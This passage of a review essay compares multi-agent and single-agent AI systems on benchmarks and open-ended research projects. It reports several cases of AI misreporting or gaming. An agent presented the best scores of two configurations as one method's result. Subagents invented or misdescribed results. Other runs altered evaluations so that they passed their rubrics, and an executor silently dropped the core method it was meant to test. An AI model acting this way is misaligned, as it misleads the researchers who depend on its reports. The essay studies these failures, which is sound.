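In practice, most teams don't achieve the saving. Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing team methods on four benchmarks and two models. The teams read more tokens than the single agent in 22 of the 24 comparisons, presumably because they took extra steps planning, communicating and repeating work.

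### Coupled and separable tasks

The scores fell into two groups. All the systems ran on OpenAI's coding program Codex, with at most four agents in a team. TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents are the general team methods, and SAIGE is the method that Yuan and colleagues propose. These are the results with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| | Terminal Bench 2.1 | NL2Repo (writing whole code repositories) | Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | AgentIF-OneDay (daily tasks) |
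|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7 | 48.7 | 51.5 | 53.6 |
| TDAG | 71.5 | 47.4 | 54.4 | 59.9 |
| DynTaskMAS | 68.3 | 44.2 | 53.4 | 65.9 |
| Graph-of-Agents | 67.5 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 52.7 |
| SAIGE | 75.5 | 49.2 | 55.2 | 71.8 |

The pattern was similar with GPT-5.6 Luna. Across both models, the three general methods did worse than the single agent in all 12 comparisons on terminal and repository tasks, but better in 9 of the 12 on research reports and daily tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) also reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone.

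Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how much a task's steps depend on one another. Terminal and repository tasks are coupled, meaning later steps often need details from much earlier in the run. Research reports and daily tasks are more separable, with long stretches of work that don't depend on one another.

In one terminal task, a team had to build a version of the video game Doom that would run on a supplied processor simulator. The agent that set up the build needed to know how the simulator arranges its memory, but the team's plan left out this dependency. That agent kept adjusting settings that weren't the problem while another kept rebuilding the game and finding that it failed, and neither had the information needed to fix it. Yuan and colleagues found this kind of deadlock mostly in teams on coupled tasks. On separable tasks, the more common failure was a single agent losing track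 of a long job and stopping early.

To avoid deadlocks, SAIGE starts with one agent and creates another only when it predicts a bridge. New agents look up information from the others when they need it, so the plan doesn't have to include every connection in advance. SAIGE scored within about two points of the single agent on the coupled benchmarks and beat it on the separable ones, by 18 points on daily tasks with DeepSeek. It did best with a limit of four agents, which makes sense because daily tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges, and cutting all of them would leave just under four pieces. With six agents, the score on daily tasks fell from 71.8 to 64.0 and the team read almost twice as many tokens.

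The results clearly show that the task matters, but the evidence that bridges are the reason is weaker. Yuan and colleagues give detailed dependency maps for only two runs, one from a terminal task and one from a daily task, and drew them after seeing the results. The benchmarks also differ in other ways. Research reports earn points for each required item they contain, and the teams wrote about three times as much text as the single agent, so the teams may have scored higher partly because they covered more.

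These scores also limit the usefulness of the 45% threshold. The single agent scored above 45% on all four benchmarks, yet teams mostly beat it on two of them. The percentages measure different things, such as tasks completed or required items included, so there is no reason to expect one cut-off to suit them all.

### Coupled work with constant communication

Coupled parts aren't always impossible to divide. Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRadio*, tested teams on 124 difficult questions about how large programs behave. One agent's discovery can change what another should be looking for, so the parts of each question depend on one another. All the agents were copies of Claude Code running Opus 4.6:

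| Arrangement | Questions answered | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32.3% | $2.96 |
| Best of six complete runs by one agent | 37.9% | $17.76 |
| Four agents that only divide the work | 39.5% | $5.38 |
| Four agents that also agree on the plan and review the results | 51.6% | $15.59 |
| The same four, with messages while they work | 62.1% | $19.45 |

In the last arrangement, messages appear between an agent's steps and never interrupt a running command. On one question, an agent worked out how to log every request to a shared server, turned on the logging and told the others. Its team then met all 16 of the grader's requirements, while the team that couldn't communicate during the work met 11.

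The $17.76 comparison is less demanding than it looks, because it keeps only the run with the best overall score of the six and doesn't combine what the agents found. The difference between the last two arrangements is better evidence, because Ren and colleagues changed little besides the timing of when agents could communicate. But messages can also do harm, as in the harness study by the Apple and EPFL team.

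### A machine-learning project as a graph

Carrying these results over to machine-learning research is a matter of judgment. If the dependency explanation is right, different parts of the same project should divide very differently:

| Part of the project | What the agents need from one another | Likely to divide well? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching papers for ideas | A short summary of each paper | Yes |
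| Testing separate ideas from the same starting program | The program, the scoring method and the final scores | Yes, with enough processors |
| Improving one program step by step | Every change, its score and its side effects | Only partly |
| Debugging one training pipeline | Exact errors, settings, file formats and earlier fixes | No |

In the leaf project, one agent could test a large pretrained network while another tests decision trees on colour measurements. Both need the photographs and the scoring method, and each returns a program and a score. Work on the small network is harder to divide, because the agent fixed a memory error by shrinking the photographs, which may have blurred the important spots. An agent that received only the later accuracy figures would not know this, and so would lack information it needed, like the agent building Doom without the memory layout. Shen and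 colleagues' relay on autoresearch, in which specialists edited one script in turn, broke more often, possibly for a similar reason.

The formal definition of a bridge is too strict for this use. Suppose ten ideas all depend on one earlier step that inspected the data, and the project ends by comparing their scores. Any two ideas then form a loop in the graph, from the inspection through one idea to the comparison and back through the other. Removing a single arrow doesn't disconnect a loop, so the graph has no bridges there, although the ideas are easy to test separately. Agents can still work separately if each one's instructions include the result of the inspection, which adds little text if the result is short. In practice, whether a task can be divided depends on how much information has to pass between the parts and whether anyone can tell in advance what that information is.

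A planner–executor design always splits the work at the same point, between choosing an experiment and running it. This should work well when the planner needs only a description and a score to make the next decision, but badly when that decision depends on something that happened in the code.

The 45% threshold is harder to apply because many research scores, such as bits per byte, aren't success rates. Medal rates are success rates, and Arbor's results in the harness study happen to fit the rule. Arbor did better than the plain agent where the plain agent won medals in 44% of runs, and the same or worse where the plain agent won them in 60% or more. But if a benchmark counted every score above the human median as a success, all those percentages would be higher for the same work.

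Research also differs from these tasks because a misunderstanding can waste an expensive training run as well as tokens. Research ideas are less independent than they appear, because the result of one experiment often shows which others are worth running.

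## What goes wrong in long, open-ended research runs

Most of the agents described so far had a score to improve. An agent given an open research question first has to decide what to measure, and later whether the answer is convincing. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave four such projects to a chain of agents. Three failed and one became a published paper.

### Four projects and one paper

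The chain has six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, plus the coding agent Claude Code. They all work from the same folder of files:

1. An idea agent combines two published papers into a new idea.
2. A hypothesis agent turns the idea into testable claims and picks datasets and baselines.
3. A planning agent writes step-by-step instructions.
4. Claude Code writes and runs the experiment.
5. An evaluation agent checks whether the code tested the hypothesis.
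6. After a failure, a revision agent can change the idea or the hypotheses.
7. An outlining agent plans the paper, and Claude Code writes it.

Trehan and Chopra's system is a planner–executor design with the planning spread over several agents. People still did some of the work. Trehan and Chopra asked the source papers' authors to comment on the ideas, stopped most of the failed experiments themselves and helped to edit the paper.

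In the first project, players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, would learn to adapt to the signalling habits of partners they had never met. The researchers who wrote one of the source papers replied that the idea agent had misread their suggestion for future work, though they still thought the question important. The project then failed in execution. Trehan and Chopra had asked for the whole program in one file, but in two runs the coding agent produced only a simplified skeleton, and a note in one version said it wouldn't play Hanabi well. The agent also kept returning to an abandoned Hanabi library after being told to use another.

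The problems in the second project began with the plan, which was to train a world model that allows for chance events together with the tree search that uses it to plan. A researcher who reviewed the idea warned that it would need a lot of computing, but the agents planned to run it for six hours on one processor. After an hour, training had completed less than 1% of the required steps. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error and replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method, which removed the main point of the project. Even a faithful implementation would have shown little, because the test was so easy that the new method and the baseline both scored almost perfectly.

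The third project went wrong in the plan, the hand-off and the execution. World models such as Dreamer learn partly by reconstructing images pixel by pixel, and the project was meant to replace the pixel comparison with one based on a pretrained vision model's features. The planning agent assumed that Dreamer could learn from a fixed set of recordings, but Dreamer has to collect its own data by acting. Claude Code rewrote Dreamer in a different software library because the instructions mentioned modern machine-learning practice. The rewritten version received zero reward throughout, and one line of code disconnected the new image comparison from the part of the network it was supposed to train. The baseline performed 95% below published results, so no meaningful comparison with it was possible.

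The successful project began with a wrong idea. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into answering a request it should refuse. The idea agent proposed that jailbreaks create a conflict inside the model, so that repeated answers to the same prompt would differ in meaning. If a share *p*ₖ of the answers has meaning *k*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

Five refusals give an entropy of 0, while two refusals, two dangerous answers and one evasive answer give 1.52. In the experiments, this entropy signal missed 85–98% of the harmful prompts, mainly because well-trained models refuse in almost the same words every time. The revision agent then made this failure the subject of the project. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required first authors to be AI systems, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this paper.

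The project recovered because its result reached an agent that was allowed to change the research question. It was also the easiest of the four projects. Trehan and Chopra chose it because it looked feasible, and it depended more on data analysis than on complicated training. People still had to point out faulty outputs and tone down the claims in the draft.

A separate evaluator caught the missing tree search in the second project and the broken baseline in the third. But it often relied on Claude Code's own reports instead of the raw logs, and then declared success when the experiment had plainly failed. The writing stage also lost information. Claude Code worked from the most recent files and overlooked the original idea, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no reason behind them. Trehan and Chopra didn't test a single agent on the same projects or remove parts of the chain,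 so these cases show how a chain can fail but not whether one agent would have done better. The models are also more than a year old.

### One agent with a published method to match

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave the whole job to a single agent, a ReAct loop running on GPT-5. They took five award-winning papers from 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the baselines and the scoring program. The agent had to invent a method that beat the baselines, with 12 hours and $10 of model calls per run.

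The agent beat the strongest baseline in one of 15 runs and finished only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In the successful run, on explaining a model's predictions on time series, it also beat the published method on one of the two main measures (0.589 against 0.463) but scored lower on the other (0.525 against 0.602).

Garikaparthi and colleagues then tried other scaffolds and changed their own in two ways. The average score below is the agent's result divided by the published method's, and a missing result counts as zero.

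| Scaffold and model | Average score | Sub-tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent, GPT-5 | 0.39 | 26.5% |
| The same agent, told the published idea | 0.53 | 56.2% |
| The same agent, with a tool for parallel jobs | 0.13 | 11.2% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 0.24 | 43.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 62.6% |

The comparison is not matched, because Claude Code and Codex used different models, had twice the time and money, and ran once per task, while the first row averages three runs. High scores can also mislead. Claude Code and Codex both scored about 0.98 on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, which is below the baseline they had to beat, about 0.99.

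Claude Code's average is low partly because Garikaparthi and colleagues threw out one of its results. The task was to match images with text in both directions. One configuration scored 79% from image to text but nearly zero from text to image, and another did the opposite. The agent reported the good score from each configuration as if a single method had produced both.

The GPT-5 agent didn't beat the baselines even when it knew the published idea. On a reinforcement-learning task, it correctly planned to train a network to generate extra training data, but the network never generated any. The agent scored 71, compared with 4,101 for the published method. The plan and the code were in the same context, so the failure didn't come from a hand-off between planner and executor. At least for GPT-5, carrying out a good idea was a serious obstacle.

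The parallel-job tool, meant to help the agent run more experiments, made things worse. In one run, the agent started three training jobs, saw that their logs were empty, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. Claude Code had a similar problem with a single job. Its training program had crashed, and the log's last update was at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed, but it decided that the output probably hadn't been written yet and kept waiting.

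### Which failures a split would remove

Garikaparthi and colleagues sorted the recurring problems into seven kinds. They didn't test a planner–executor version, so the right-hand column is a judgement based on the other systems.

| What went wrong | Would a separate planner help? |
|---|---|
| The agent trusted a weak idea without first checking that the baseline worked | Probably not, unless another agent checks the evidence |
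| It adjusted small settings when the whole approach needed to change | Perhaps, if the planner has to propose different kinds of idea |
| It changed several things at once, or changed the evaluation, so scores no longer showed progress | Yes, if each request covers one change and the scaffold does the scoring |
| It kept repairing the first approach that ran | Perhaps, because the planner has less invested in the code |
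| It started long runs before testing the code, or left no time for final scoring | Not by itself |
| It lost track of parallel experiments | Yes, if ordinary code keeps the list of jobs |
| Logs filled its context, and summaries dropped important details | Yes for the logs, but a report can drop the same details |

Several of these remedies don't need a second agent. A scaffold can keep the evaluation fixed, maintain a list of jobs and block long runs until a short test has worked, whether or not a separate planner chooses the experiments. The last row is the strongest case for a separate planner.

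Splitting the work probably wouldn't make the agents' ideas more varied. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs on the task about forgetting. In every run, the agent proposed the same basic method under a different name, adding a small set of trainable weights and penalising changes to the important ones. Several planners running on the same model might well propose it too.

### Executors that don't follow the plan

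Separating the planner from the executor also adds the risk that the executor won't do what the planner wrote. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured this on household games, websites and software repairs in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* A model wrote a plan, and a ReAct agent running on the same model received the plan in its prompt. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out, in the planned order, every step that the program could match to an action.

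The agents kept to between 12% and 45% of their plans on the household game ALFWorld, the software repairs and one of the two web benchmarks, depending on the model and the benchmark. They kept to long plans much less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These figures are rough because the program that checked whether agents kept to their plans agreed only weakly with two human annotators (kappa 0.31 and 0.34), and the humans agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35).

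Leaving a plan isn't always a mistake, since an agent may find that a step is unnecessary. Oota and colleagues also ran scaffolds that force the agent through the plan, which helps to separate obedience from success. These are the success rates with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Fixed plan, enforced | Orchestrator with workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 84.0% |
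| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 53.7% |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 4.1% |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. Enforcing a fixed plan helped on ALFWorld but did worse than no plan on WebArena, so strictly following a plan can't explain most of the orchestrator's advantage. The orchestrator splits the task into smaller goals and gives each to a worker, which may help because each worker has less to track. The orchestrator may also use more model calls.

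A research plan is harder to follow than a shopping task, and departing from it matters more. If the plan calls for tree search and the executor leaves it out, the experiment tests a different idea, whereas a shopping agent can skip a step on a website and still buy the right item. AIM therefore checks its code against each idea.

### Ideas that look better before anyone tries them

Even an executor that follows its plan faithfully can't make a poor idea work, and poor ideas are hard to recognise in advance. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes an experiment on earlier models in which 43 researchers were each randomly assigned an idea for a new prompting technique to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers, who didn't know where their ideas came from, spent an average of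 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method.

Expert reviewers had scored the ideas from 1 to 10 beforehand, and reviewers from a similar group scored the finished projects. Neither group knew who had written the ideas.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
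| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more, and they finished lower on all four. The final gap was not statistically significant when each project counted once, so the experiment doesn't show that the human ideas were better in the end.

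Reviewers who saw only an idea tended to assume it would work. Once they had results, they checked whether the method beat simple alternatives, what it cost and whether the experiment was sound. The model also proposed studies that were too ambitious. In six of its projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Leaving out those six projects didn't change the findings.

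When a planner ranks ideas before running them, an idea can rank highly for reasons that have little to do with whether it works. A short experiment on each of several ideas may be more useful than a longer discussion of which one sounds best. Si and colleagues' study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old, and in TasteVal the newest planners beat human experts. But the TasteVal planners could check a score after each experiment and revise their ideas, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to commit to an idea in advance.

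### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on two research questions with no score to optimize. One was about controlling language models' personas, and the other was about detecting when a tabular-data model's inputs no longer resemble its training data. The questions came from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The original authors graded the agent's papers.

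One main agent ran each project in a scaffold called OpenClaw and could hand work to subagents with fresh contexts. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for GPUs. One subagent reviewed the finished paper and saw nothing else.

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing processors and ran hundreds of experiments. The only bug that needed human help was in OpenClaw. Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

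The agents gave up on good ideas too early. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. On the other question, the agent tried six approaches on data with artificial changes, dropped all six within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that no such detector could be built. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

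The reviewer subagent found many of the same faults as the human graders and never recommended acceptance. The main agent responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. It could have started again with a fresh subagent that knew nothing of the failed approach, but it lacked the judgement to use subagents well and rarely used them for that.

Delegation also led to false reports. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misdescribed a result. The main agent, which had been told to check such work, caught all five. They found no significant reward hacking, whereas in the Agentic Scientist's runs, altered evaluations passed every rubric. These papers' weakness was that they drew broad negative conclusions from small experiments.

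The results were similar when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, at a setting that also coordinates several agents. This agent used real changes in data, which was an improvement, but it spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for testing its best candidate. The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the original scaffold using the logs of earlier pilot runs. It rewrote many of the rules based on single incidents and didn't fix the main problems.

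Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way. The original authors had worked for months, while the AI had six days. Kirgis and colleagues say that some members of their own team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have affected how they designed the test. Still, Owen drew a similar conclusion from InnovationEval.

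### A community of agents without a chief planner

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall on a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks. People supplied the topics, hardware and budgets. The agents organised themselves, with no single agent planning for the whole group. They ran their own studies, posted them to a shared server, talked in chat rooms and reviewed each other's work.

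When agents recalculated headline results from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. They were worse at interpreting results than at checking them. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. One group plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as evidence that self-improvement had collapsed.

Reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly described the problem. Running code worked better. When an agent turned reviewers' criticisms into tests on the original data, tests of the major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. An agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious fault in each, including a checking program that looked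 up the answers.

A planner that receives only a written report has much the same disadvantage as those text-only reviewers. Letting the planner or an independent checker run code on the saved results would remove much of that disadvantage.

The agents' studies offered new ideas much less often than papers accepted at major conferences. The preprint compares 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones) with 166 such papers. A new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem appeared in 20% of the agents' studies, compared with 90% of the conference papers. A solution that beat the strongest baseline appeared in 11%, compared with 76%. Conferences select for these qualities, so the comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage. When two Gemini models judged the agents' studies against ordinary human preprints on a ten-point scale, the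 agents' studies were 0.39 points behind on novelty and about two points ahead on rigour. The lead in rigour came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for repeating experiments.

Sharing results could also narrow the search. In controlled trials, agents that saw each other's scores clustered around an early leader. Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem of originality either. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested models including Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a task that required improving a score. The models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

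More agents also leave people with more to check. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), groups of agents worked for a few weeks and produced notes, proofs, code and draft papers that the researchers expected to spend months reviewing. The paper cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time they save checking its work.
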